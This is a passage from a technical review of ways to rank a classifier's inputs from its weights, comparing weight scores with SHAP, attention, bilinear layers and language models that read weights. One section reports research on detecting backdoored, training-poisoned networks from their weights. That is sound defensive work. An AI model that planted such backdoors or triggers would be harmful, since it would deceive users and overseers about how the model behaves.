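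Mendez and colleagues compared the network's weight-based scores with partial least squares, a linear method that is standard in this field, not with an attribution method. They compared the connection-weight scores with the linear model's coefficients, and the Garson scores with VIP, the linear method's measure of unsigned importance. They also retrained both models on 100 random resamples of the data. They counted a metabolite as significant if the 95% interval of its signed score excluded zero, or if the interval of its unsigned score lay above a cut-off.

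| Network score and linear counterpart | Correlation | Significant in network | Significant in linear model | Shared | Shared if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights, coefficients | 0.85 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 11 |
| Garson, VIP | 0.75 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The last column gives the overlap expected by chance. Random lists of 25 and 23 out of 52 metabolites would share 11 on average, so the overlap of 17 is less impressive than it looks. The shorter Garson lists agree better, although the underlying scores are less correlated.

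Mendez and colleagues call the similarity surprising and take it as a sign that both weight scores are valid. But agreement is what one would expect if the problem is nearly linear. The S-shaped function in their hidden units is almost straight around its middle, where

$$\varphi(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$$

At $z = 1$, the error of this approximation is only 0.02. If the sums in the hidden units mostly stay in that range, the logit is approximately

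$$f(x) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac14 \sum_i \Big(\sum_k v_k W_{ki}\Big)\, x_i$$

The network then behaves like a linear model whose coefficients are the connection-weight scores divided by four, and the earlier objections to signed sums no longer apply.

The test results fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.90 for the network and 0.89 for the linear model, so the network gained almost nothing from being able to model nonlinear relationships. This is only weak evidence of linearity, because the test set had fewer than 30 people. Still, a user can easily run the same check. If a linear model predicts as well as the network, the linear model's coefficients are easier to defend than any score computed from two layers of weights. If the network is clearly better, the agreement Mendez and colleagues found gives no reason to trust its connection weights.

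### Retraining on the top inputs

To decide between their two rankings, An and colleagues trained new networks on each ranking's top 15 inputs. They measured recall in the top 20, meaning how many of the test patients' 96 positive peptides the network placed among the 20 best candidates for their patient. Most mRNA vaccines can carry up to about 20 peptides. The networks trained on SHAP's 15 inputs had higher recall, both on average and in the best run.

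They then removed inputs one at a time, starting with the one SHAP ranked lowest, and trained 30 networks at each step. Recall fell sharply between seven inputs and six. NetStab Rank and Mutation at Anchor were both among the last seven remaining, which is the best evidence that the weight ranking had placed them too low.

This comparison is narrow, however, because two random lists of 15 out of 31 inputs share about seven, so the result depends on the eight or fewer inputs unique to each list. Some inputs also carry similar information. NetMHCpan and MixMHCpred, for example, both predict whether cells will display a peptide, so a list that includes one may lose little by leaving out the other. A new network's success depends on how well the inputs work as a set, which a ranking of individual inputs isn't designed to measure. Its success also shows what the inputs could contribute, not what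 the original network did with them. The same limit applies to the face experiments that kept only the top 2% of pixels.

We, ights did better in an older and larger comparison. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000), in *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, compared 16 ranking methods on seven real classification problems, including credit approval, heart disease and breast cancer. They removed inputs from the bottom of each ranking, trained at least ten networks on every remaining set and looked for the smallest set with the best accuracy. The best method fixes an input at a constant value and measures how much the network's performance drops. Two methods based directly on the size of first-layer weights came second and third, ahead of all five gradient methods.

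Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa probably helped the weight-based methods by scaling every input to run from 0 to 1 and by averaging each ranking over ten networks, whereas An and colleagues used one. The margins were often small. With three inputs on the diabetes data, the winner reached 77.3% and the two weight-based methods reached 77.0%. The type of method didn't determine the results, since another method that fixes inputs at a constant value came last.

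Without weight decay, one of the weight-based methods (BL2) and four of the gradient methods preferred input sets of different sizes in all seven problems. With weight decay, all five arrived at the same number of inputs and the same accuracy in six of the seven problems, so they had probably chosen the same inputs. This would be expected if weight decay ties the size of the weights to the size of the gradients, as it does exactly in deep linear networks. However, weight decay tended to improve the worst methods and harm several of the best.

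Selected inputs can also be tested without a network. In *Detecting SNP markers discriminating horse breeds by deep learning*, Manzoori, Khaltabadi Farahani and colleagues (2023) ranked about 50,000 genetic markers by three weight-based scores. They then used the top markers to assign 795 horses to 37 breeds with a separate statistical method. One score was a marker's largest absolute weight into the first layer of a network with two hidden layers. The others were Garson and connection-weight scores from networks with one hidden layer.

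| Markers used | Largest first-layer weight | Connection weights | Garson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 624 horses | 274 horses | 256 horses |
| 200 | 755 | 705 | 629 |
| 350 | 781 | 776 | 776 |

These are correct assignments at the least strict of four thresholds. The crudest score was far ahead with 100 markers, but the reason may be the deeper network rather than the formula. By 350 markers the difference had almost disappeared, so a retraining test that keeps many inputs can hide large differences between rankings. Manzoori and colleagues did not include any attribution method in the comparison, and they used the same horses to choose the markers and to run this test.

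The study also shows how easily agreement can be overstated. Manzoori and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the Garson and connection-weight scores, but they calculated it only for the 185 markers that appeared in both top-460 lists. That overlap is far larger than the four markers expected by chance, though the correlation leaves out the other 275 markers in each list.

Retraining sometimes fails to separate rankings. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared five attribution methods on real tabular data by removing inputs and retraining. The gap between the methods was about 1.7% of the score, with overlapping confidence intervals, and the paper concludes that all five find comparably important inputs. As in the image tests, the remaining inputs may also have supplied the same information as the removed ones.

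### Stability across training runs

Retraining the same network from different starting weights can change its input ranking even if its accuracy stays the same. *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights* (Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa, 2021) found that the Garson score, connection weights and a third weight-based method gave fairly stable rankings on artificial data but considerably less stable ones on real data. A related doctoral thesis, *Uso e estabilidade de seletores de variáveis baseados nos pesos de conexão* (Costa, 2021), tested 28 network designs on 16 datasets and found that stability depended on both the training settings and the ranking formula.

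SHAP rankings are also unstable. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether medical supplies had travelled by air or by land and sea, using 47 inputs from 5,964 shipments. They repeated the training 20 times with different splits of the data and compared the five most important inputs by SHAP. For their baseline neural network, the overlap between two runs (shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list) averaged 0.38, so two top fives typically had fewer than three inputs in common. For two methods based on decision trees, the overlap averaged 0.76 and 0.80. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that adding irrelevant inputs can also change the SHAP rankings of networks whose layer sizes stay fixed.

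These studies use different data and different measures of stability, so they don't settle whether weight rankings or SHAP rankings are more stable. But they do give reason not to rely on a ranking from a single network, such as the one in *TransNRank*. Bootstrap intervals like those of Mendez and colleagues are a good remedy because they show which inputs' scores change across retrained networks.

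Stability doesn't prove that a ranking is correct, since listing the inputs alphabetically is also stable. Demanding stability can even be a mistake when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two inputs are almost identical, and one training run puts all the weight on the first while the next puts it all on the second, with equally good predictions. A ranking that stays the same across both runs must be wrong about one of the networks. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue along these lines in *The Attribution Impossibility* that with such inputs no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In practice, the two inputs can be treated as tied or ranked as a group. This applies to column norms as much as to SHAP.

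### Disagreement among attribution methods

SHAP is a less convincing check on the weights because attribution methods often disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite tests by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between widely used methods was below 0.5. Given that disagreement, a correlation of 0.29 between weights and SHAP seems weaker evidence against the weights. In *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, a study of blood samples and ADHD, the top 20 genes by SHAP and the top 20 by permutation importance had only two in common.

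Methods that measure nearly the same thing can rank inputs very similarly. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) splits a model's output into parts for single inputs and for combinations of inputs. On neural networks for five real datasets, its importance rankings had an average correlation of about 0.93 with those of two versions of SHAP. By contrast, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports essentially no correlation between the rankings of SHAP and nuSHAP, which it presents as a more rigorous alternative. Weights and SHAP don't share choices such as the baseline and how to replace absent inputs, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement is informative only between methods that do.

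For a shipment of test kits to Nigeria in the freight study, SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive score in most models, while LIME gave it a negative one. Balfaqih and Arief explain that SHAP compared this quantity with those of typical shipments, whereas LIME measured the slope near this shipment. Both scores can be right, but a logistics manager who sees the opposite signs is unlikely to realize this.

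Differences between models also cause rankings to disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between methods applied to one model from conflicts between models that make the same predictions. In the freight study, all six models were between 83% and 87% accurate, yet the average overlap between their top five inputs was 0.44. The linear model and the smaller networks relied more on the destination country, and the others relied more on quantity, price and weight.

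Fluri, in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, compared five attribution methods on three criteria, using tasks that involved predicting a number rather than a class. The comparison included no weight-based score. One criterion, predictive power, measured how well the scores matched the true effects in simulated data. The best method in the simplest setting was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's output with its output for a baseline case. It explained only 23.6% of the variation in the true effects, and this fell to 17.4% when the inputs were strongly correlated.

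The method of comparison may explain part of the shortfall. Fluri set the baseline to the inputs' average and averaged the signed scores over many cases, so the positive and negative scores for a linear effect cancel, however strong the effect is. The networks had also learned the task imperfectly, so a correct description of a network could still differ from the truth.

The other two yardsticks need no known truth, so Fluri could also apply them to house prices and stock returns. Infidelity asks whether the scores $\phi_i$ predict what happens to the output when small random amounts $\eta_i$ are subtracted from the inputs:

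$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \eta_i\,\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x-\eta)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Sensitivity is how much the scores change when the case changes slightly. Lower is better for both sensitivity and infidelity. On the real data, the methods had similar infidelity but widely different sensitivity. Integrated gradients had the lowest sensitivity on both sets of house prices, and LIME had the lowest on stock returns.

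Infidelity and sensitivity would both unfairly favor weights. In logistic regression, subtracting $\eta$ from the inputs lowers the logit by $\sum_i \eta_i w_i$, so the raw weights have zero infidelity. Correct contribution scores such as $w_i(x_i - m_i)$ generally don't. When the shifts are small, infidelity favors scores that measure slopes. Sensitivity is zero for any weight score in any network, because the weights are the same for every case.

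Attribution methods get better support from a test that changes inputs substantially. Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest with their averages, without changing the models. The predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 when they replaced five random inputs. Most inputs were yes/no indicators, whose average is not a possible value, so they repeated the test with values drawn from real shipments and got changes of 19.3 and 5.9 points. SHAP therefore found inputs that the models used. The same test would work for column norms and would have been a useful addition to *TransNRank*, since it needs no retraining.

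Even the improved version can create impossible shipments, such as one bound for two countries at once. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) finds that shuffling an input without regard to the others inflates the importance of two inputs in Boston house-price data, although the overall effect was small for the neural network it tested. Attribution methods can also credit suppressor variables, as they did on the simulated images.

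### When a weight ranking is still useful

A hospital may publish a trained network but not its patients' records. SHAP and permutation importance would then have no real cases to work on, but a weight score needs only the network's weights. Hu and colleagues similarly justify using Garson's method by noting that it needs no further training. If the hospital hadn't standardised the inputs, it would also have to publish each input's standard deviation.

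Anyone with the full set of weights can also run the network on invented cases, for example by drawing each input at random around its published average. Unlike a weight score, this accounts for which hidden units are on. But drawing the inputs independently ignores their correlations, so some of the invented patients could not exist.

Speed is another reason to start with the weights. In the freight study, SHAP needed 10,000 model evaluations for each shipment explained, or 120 million in total. With 50,000 genetic markers, a column norm is a quick first filter before running a slower method on the shortlist. But the filter may discard inputs like Mutation at Anchor that the slower method could have found.

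Weights are most reliable for proving that an input has no effect. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, studied classifiers of handwritten digits whose weights were restricted to {0, 1} or {−1, 0, 1}. Many pixels had a weight of zero to every hidden unit, so they couldn't influence the answer. On average, these pixels made up 47% of those that SHAP marked as relevant. The share fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37% with a million, which suggests that much of the error came from estimating SHAP values by sampling. Checking the weight matrix would have ruled out all of these pixels. In ordinary networks, few inputs have weights of exactly zero unless the training method forces them to zero, so this check will seldom rule out many inputs.

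## Reading the weights of transformer classifiers

An and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between input-layer weights and SHAP importance in a transformer that classifies peptides. Transformers are harder to read than the networks with one hidden layer because they mix their inputs in proportions that they recalculate for each case. Some of their weights determine those proportions, and others determine what gets mixed.

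### From an input to the logit

*Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) introduced the FT-Transformer, the standard transformer design for classifying the rows of a table, such as patients described by their age and blood values. In simplified form, an input's value reaches the logit in four steps.

1. The network multiplies the value $x_i$ by a learned vector $e_i$ and adds a fixed offset $b_i$. The result, $t_i = b_i + x_i e_i$, is the input's token. An extra class token starts out the same in every case.
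2. Attention heads add to each token a mixture of vectors from all the tokens.
3. A small network with a nonlinear function, the feed-forward part, transforms each token separately. Steps 2 and 3 repeat in every layer.
4. The network multiplies the final class token by an output vector $v$ and adds a bias, which gives the logit.

The vectors $e_i$ form a table with one column per input. Ranking the inputs by column norm would ignore everything from step 2 onwards.

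For one attention head, write the tokens as the rows of a table $X$. The head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,X\,W_V W_O$$

where $d_k$ is the number of columns in $W_K$. The softmax turns each row of raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Row $i$ of the attention map $A$ therefore gives the shares in which token $i$ receives vectors from the others. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, compare $A$ to a router, while the product $W_V W_O$ determines what moves along each route. A heat map of $W_V$ alone means little. Multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible matrix, and $W_O$ by the inverse, changes both tables and leaves the head's output as it was.

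### The score along the direct path

The simplest transformer has one layer with one head, and no feed-forward part or normalisation. If $\alpha_j(x)$ is the share of attention that the class token gives to token $j$, the logit is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j \alpha_j(x)\; t_j\,W_V W_O\,v$$

The constant $c$ covers the bias and the class token's own starting vector. Inserting $t_i = b_i + x_i e_i$ shows that the part proportional to the input's value is $\alpha_i(x)\,x_i\,S_i$, with

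$$S_i = e_i\,W_V W_O\,v$$

$S_i$ is the transformer's counterpart of the connection-weight score. Computing it requires only the weight file, plus each input's standard deviation if the inputs have different scales. The score omits $\alpha_i(x)$, and including it can completely change which inputs appear to drive the classifier.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs with $S_1 = 6$ and $S_2 = 0$, no offsets, and $c = -1$. The class token's raw attention scores are 0 for itself, 0 for input 1 and $2.3\,x_2$ for input 2. The class token's own vector adds nothing more to the logit. Since $e^{2.3}$ is about 10, switching input 2 from 0 to 1 cuts input 1's share of the attention from 1/3 to 1/12.

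| Case $(x_1, x_2)$ | Attention to inputs 1 and 2 | Logit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 | (2.0, −1.5) |
| (1, 1) | 0.08, 0.83 | −0.5 | (0.5, −1.0) |

Input 2 flips the decision although its direct-path score is zero. The gradient includes this effect:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \alpha_i\,S_i + \alpha_i\,\kappa_i\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the rise in the input's raw attention score per unit of $x_i$, and $m_i = t_i W_V W_O v$ is what the input's token would add to the logit if it had all the attention. $\bar m$ is the attention-weighted average of the $m_i$. In this small network the weights also determine $\kappa_i$, but $\alpha_i$, $m_i$ and $\bar m$ depend on the case.

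Layer normalisation adds a further complication in real transformers. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a token has no offset, this makes the values 1 and 100 indistinguishable, because their vectors differ only in length. With an offset, the effect of the value levels off as it grows, which no fixed multiplier on $S_i$ can reproduce.

Each head also has its own attention map and therefore its own score for every input. Adding the scores up makes sense only if the heads distribute their attention in the same way. With several layers, a vector can also pass through one head after another. In each of three layers with eight heads, it can stay where it is or move through any of the heads, which gives $9^3 - 1 = 728$ routes that use at least one head, before counting the feed-forward parts. (Transformers trained to have mostly zero weights leave fewer routes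 to follow.)

### Attention maps are not weights

A transformer computes attention maps for each case from that case's inputs and from weights such as $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which stay fixed once training ends. People often mistake the maps for weights because both are tables of numbers that papers draw as heat maps. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) writes the FT-Transformer's attention as an array with a separate entry for each case, layer, head and pair of inputs. For 4,000 cases with ten inputs each, a model with three layers of eight heads produces 9.6 million attention values, none of which is in the weight file.

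Ranking inputs by attention belongs with the attribution methods because it requires running the network on cases. The paper that introduced the FT-Transformer averages the class token's attention over heads, layers and cases. The resulting ranking agreed with a permutation test's ranking about as well as integrated gradients did, and computing it takes only one run per case. The paper notes that the attention and integrated gradients rankings could still differ from each other.

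Attention gives the size of each share, which $S_i$ leaves out, but not what the share contains or whether it raises or lowers the logit. Suppose that in the small example the offset $b_2$ gave input 2 a raw attention score of 2.3 in every case, and that $e_2$ were zero. Input 2 would then rank first by attention, with 83%, although changing its value could never change the logit.

### A skin-lesion model and a gene classifier

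Christopoulos, Spanos and colleagues (2025), in *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, ranked inputs by attention in a medical model. It classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant from a photograph and two small tables, one about the lesion and one about the patient. For each table, they took the attention map of the last layer, removed the class token and each input's attention to itself, and rescaled the rows. An input's importance is the average attention it receives from the other inputs, over all cases. (The printed formula divides by the attention to all inputs except the receiving one, which would turn a share of 0.9 into a score of 9. The text describes ordinary rescaling.)

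Age, the number of lesions and skin type ranked highest by attention among the facts about the patient. Christopoulos and colleagues point out that dermatologists also consider these facts important. But the ranking doesn't show how much each fact affects the classification, because it comes from the transformers that process the tables. The team trained those transformers to match facts with photographs, then froze them and trained a separate linear classifier on the outputs. The ranking would be exactly the same even if that classifier gave zero weight to everything from the tables.

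Their comparison of classifiers trained with and without the tables is more informative. On one dataset, accuracy was 76.1% with photographs alone, 89.6% with facts about the lesion added, and 90.9% with facts about the patient also added. The last gain was about three of 230 test images, so the table containing age added little to what the other data already supplied. Replacing everyone's age with the average and counting the changed predictions would test the ranking directly.

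The gene classifier by Liu, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *ScAtt*, combines attention with weights. It predicts whether a brain cell comes from a person with Alzheimer's disease, using the activity of 23,537 genes. The data cover 95,186 cells from 17 people, and each of 14 cell types has its own model. Liu and colleagues cite Garson's method and connection weights as their inspiration, and score the genes by

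$$\big|\,P_{\text{control}} - P_{\text{Alzheimer's}}\,\big|, \qquad P_c = F_c\,T_c\,O_c$$

For each class $c$, $F_c$ holds the first-layer weights and $O_c$ holds the output weights. If $F_c$ and $T_c$ are the same for both classes, this is the size of a connection-weight score for the logit, the difference between the two outputs.

The difficult term is $T_c$, which stands for the whole transformer in between. Liu and colleagues obtain it by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers. Computing the rollout requires inputs as well as weights. For example, *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) tests the attention of FT-Transformers separately on each of 4,000 table rows and on their average.

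The attention map's dimensions don't fit the formula either. In this classifier each token is a cell, so the map describes which cells exchange information and has no entries for genes. With all 10,383 pericytes in the training data as tokens, the map has 10,383 rows and columns. The model for pericytes uses vectors of 16 numbers, so the formula needs a 16-by-16 matrix. $W_V W_O$ has that shape and acts on the gene side, but the paper doesn't explain how it turns the map into a matrix of the right size. The code is public, so readers can find out what Liu and colleagues computed.

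As evidence for the ranking, they report that it recovered 43 of 45 genes linked to Alzheimer's by genetic studies and 542 of 584 proposed drug targets. A standard statistical tool, selecting the same number of genes per cell type, found 35 and 493. These totals combine the lists for all 14 cell types. Fourteen random lists, each containing 17% of the genes, would together include about 93% of any set of genes, which matches the share of drug targets the new method found. The new method's lists also overlap less between cell types, so combining them covers more genes even if the ranking is uninformative. A comparison with random lists of the same sizes would show how much of the result is due to chance.

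The top-ranked genes suggest that the classifier may be relying on a person's sex. *XIST*, a gene active in women's cells and hardly at all in men's, ranks first in three cell types. In another cell type, the top two genes are *TTTY14* and *UTY*, which lie on the Y chromosome. Liu and colleagues cite research connecting *XIST* with Alzheimer's, but the training data came from only 11 people, and an uneven mix of men and women would make sex a useful clue. In that case, a high score could correctly show that the classifier relies on a gene without showing that the gene is involved in the disease.

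### Naming what the weights of larger transformers do

Gentile and colleagues read $W_V W_O$ directly in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_V W_O = \sum_r \sigma_r\, p_r\, q_r^\top$$

Each part responds to one direction $p_r$ in the incoming vector and writes another direction $q_r$ with strength $\sigma_r$. The direct-path contribution of a token $t$ at full attention is therefore $\sum_r \sigma_r\,(t\cdot p_r)(q_r\cdot v)$, with one term for each part. CLIP can work as a binary classifier by comparing an image with two captions, such as "land bird" and "water bird". The difference between the captions' vectors then serves as $v$.

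The shared space makes it possible to name the directions. Gentile and colleagues described each $q_r$ as a combination of a few phrases from a large dictionary of concepts, without using any images. They described one direction with "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another with "late december" and "winterwear".

They then tested the names on photographs of land birds and water birds. A language model picked out the directions whose names concerned backgrounds, and they set the strengths of those directions to zero. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random parts instead lowered it to 45.1%. This is good evidence that the names were right and that the classifier had relied on backgrounds. A similar attempt to suppress violence and nudity had much less effect. Given unsafe text as the query, the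 model retrieved the matching safe image 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%.

The weights here give a list of things a head can write. As Gentile and colleagues note, the actual effect also depends on the attention and on how well the incoming tokens match $p_r$, so the list doesn't show which part of a given photograph decided its class. The naming method also doesn't work for the table classifier, which has no captions to compare its directions with.

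In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inputs that activate individual features inside language models. Each feature detects some pattern in the text. An auxiliary network called a transcoder extracts the features from a feed-forward layer. An earlier feature's influence on a later one is the earlier feature's activation on the current text multiplied by a fixed connection strength that depends only on weights.

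WeightLens uses the fixed connection strengths to find words with exceptionally strong connections to a feature, either directly or through earlier features. It then runs the model on each word alone and keeps the words that activate the feature. It kept at least one word for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the other features depend on context, so no single word activates them.

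Explanations read from the weights need to be checked by running the model. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma responds to forms of the word "all", but the words with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. The response can be explained from the weights indirectly, through a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 whose strongest direct connections are from words including "All", "all" and "ALL". Tracing the model on the phrase "The team completed all" confirmed the connection between the two features.

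The check can also reject a real connection. For example, a feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted" has a strong link to one that responds to plotting commands in computer code, but neither word alone activates the second feature. For a classifier of table rows, the equivalent procedure would be to take the inputs with the largest $S_i$ as candidates and then change them in real rows. It would still miss inputs that affect the output only by redirecting attention, like input 2 in the small example.

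### Language models as readers of weights

A more recent idea is to give the weights to a language model and ask what they do. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to read transformers with about 2,000 weights that classify four-token sequences into ten classes. At first the language model had to simulate a whole feed-forward block in one step, and its accuracy stalled at 45%, the same as a shortcut that ignores the feed-forward weights. When it did only the multiplications by weight matrices and ordinary code did the rest, the simulation was 99% accurate on transformers the language model had never seen.

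That shows that the reader can extract numbers from the weights accurately, but it doesn't produce an explanation. Anyone with the weight file can also run the small transformer directly, with far less computation.

Kabra and colleagues then trained a reader to answer 17 questions about a network, such as whether it has dead units or how large certain matrices are. They used the answers to look for backdoors, in which an attacker trains the network to output a chosen class whenever a trigger token appears. Although the reader's training data included no backdoors, its AUROC was 0.93 for one common kind and 0.81 across four kinds. For very faint backdoors, its AUROC was 0.77, while a hand-built statistic that did well on the common kind fell to 0.45.

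The trigger is about as decisive as an input can be, but none of the 17 questions is about which token it is. The closest is a yes-or-no question about whether the network has learned an input-specific shortcut. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model not specially trained for the task. From weights alone, GPT-6 Astra picked out a small language model poisoned during training in all 10 runs, but it never found the trigger.

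General-purpose models do better at recognising what a network is for. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises the original experiments by Takehi and colleagues, in which Astra was given the raw weights of four game-playing networks and named all four games. Goworek and colleagues repeated this three times with both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and each model gave 12 correct answers out of 12. Both models fell to chance when the weights were shuffled.

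Most of the information came from the first layer, whose weights show where each kind of object appears on the board. A person can also see this in a heat map. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that Astra read networks with 353 weights reliably without tools, but did worse on networks with 3,457.

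Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, again without tools. These were convolutional networks with about 125,000 weights, not transformers, and two of them were binary classifiers that told cats from dogs with 88% accuracy. Opus suggested the right dataset for one of the two, with 35% confidence, but named a collection of real and AI-generated pictures for the other.

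In one of these two answers, Opus used 10 of the 78 hidden units to calculate that the evidence for the class was strongest in the top row of the image and weakened steadily towards the bottom. It concluded that the network relied on heads and ears. Ahmed recalculated the evidence with all 78 units and found the peak in the second row, with much smaller differences between rows. Opus's explanation was plausible, but the other weights didn't support it.

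Opus filled other gaps by assuming familiar datasets. It mistook a satellite-image classifier, which was 99.57% accurate, for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs in a network trained on CIFAR-10, Opus found the outputs that belonged together, but all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Most of these tests were run only once. It may also be impossible for any reader to follow so many weights by hand.

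Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave the model Astra small networks and let it write Python code and run each network up to 50 times. Astra passed all 448 tests whose answers followed from the weights and the task description, such as finding the highest output of a six-layer ReLU network within stated input ranges. It passed 65 of 126 reading tasks graded on real data it hadn't seen. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

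The weights are enough to determine which input could move a classifier's logit furthest within stated ranges, but finding which input decides most real cases also requires knowing what those cases are.

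## Networks designed so that their weights can be read

Weights are hard to read mainly because the hidden units apply nonlinear functions, so some researchers change the network instead of the reading method. They either replace the nonlinear function with one that linear algebra can handle exactly, or force most weights to be zero so that there are few connections to follow.

### Multiplying two weighted sums

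In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit has two rows of weights, one in the matrix $W$ and one in a second matrix $U$. The unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, with no ReLU or other nonlinear function. Leaving out biases,

$$h_k = \Big(\sum_i W_{ki}\,x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j U_{kj}\,x_j\Big), \qquad f(x) = \sum_k v_k h_k$$

Multiplying out the brackets turns the logit into a sum over pairs of inputs. Since $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are the same number, their two coefficients can be averaged, which gives a symmetric matrix $Q$:

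$$Q_{ij} = \frac12\sum_k v_k\,\big(W_{ki}U_{kj} + W_{kj}U_{ki}\big), \qquad f(x) = x^\top Q\,x$$

$Q$ has one row and one column per input, and it is the whole classifier. The same $Q$ applies to every case, whereas the earlier three-input ReLU network had four different gradients, depending on which units were on. Rescaling is no longer a problem either, because multiplying a unit's row of $W$ by 10 and dividing its row of $U$ by 10 leaves $Q$ unchanged. Two different symmetric matrices also can't give the same logit for every $x$.

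A table of pairs is still hard to take in if there are many inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, simplify it by using the eigenvectors of $Q$. For a symmetric matrix these directions $q_r$ are at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_r$, the factor by which $Q$ stretches it. The logit then splits exactly into signed squares:

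$$f(x) = \sum_r \lambda_r\,(q_r \cdot x)^2$$

Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can only raise the logit, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it.

Take a classifier whose logit is the product of two inputs, $f(x) = x_1x_2$. One hidden unit is enough, with weights (1, 0) in $W$ and (0, 1) in $U$. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1x_2 = \frac12\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 - \frac12\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2$$

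The eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the inputs, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. For inputs (3, 1), the sum contributes 4 and the difference contributes −1, which gives the correct logit of 3. The classifier outputs yes when the two inputs have the same sign.

No ranking of single inputs could show this, because the two inputs play identical roles in the product $x_1x_2$ and any fair score ties them. A score that ignores signs would also tie them for $f(x) = \tfrac12(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$ if both inputs vary in the same way. Yet at the input (1, 2), the product gives a logit of 2 and the difference of squares gives −1.5. The two classifiers have the same eigenvalues and differ only in their eigenvectors.

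Without biases, $f(-x) = f(x)$, so the network can't compute a weighted sum. With standardised inputs, a patient far above average on every measurement would get the same logit as one equally far below. Adding a constant input of 1 fixes this by giving $Q$ an extra row and column for linear effects. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that this did no harm.

The eigenvectors still depend on the inputs' units. If $x_1$ is measured in months instead of years, the eigenvectors are again the sum and difference of the two inputs, but written with $x_1$ in years, these are $12x_1 + x_2$ and $12x_1 - x_2$. Both decompositions are exact, so the inputs need a common scale before anyone interprets the eigenvectors.

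Typical sensitivity still depends on the data too, but much less data is needed. The gradient is $2Qx$, so the average gradient outer product is

$$G = 4\,Q\,M\,Q$$

where $M$ holds the average of each product $x_i x_j$ over the cases. A hospital that published a bilinear classifier with its patients' averages and covariances would let outsiders compute $G$ exactly, without any individual records. For a ReLU network, these summary figures are not enough.

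### Eigenvectors of handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. A linear layer converts the 784 pixels into 512 numbers, and one bilinear layer converts those into ten outputs. Each digit's output has its own $Q$, whose eigenvectors can be mapped back to the pixels and drawn as images. Unlike pictures of first-layer weights, these images take the output weights into account.

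For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. An upward curve at the top right is one pattern that counts against a 5. For trousers, the leading eigenvector detects the gap between the legs.

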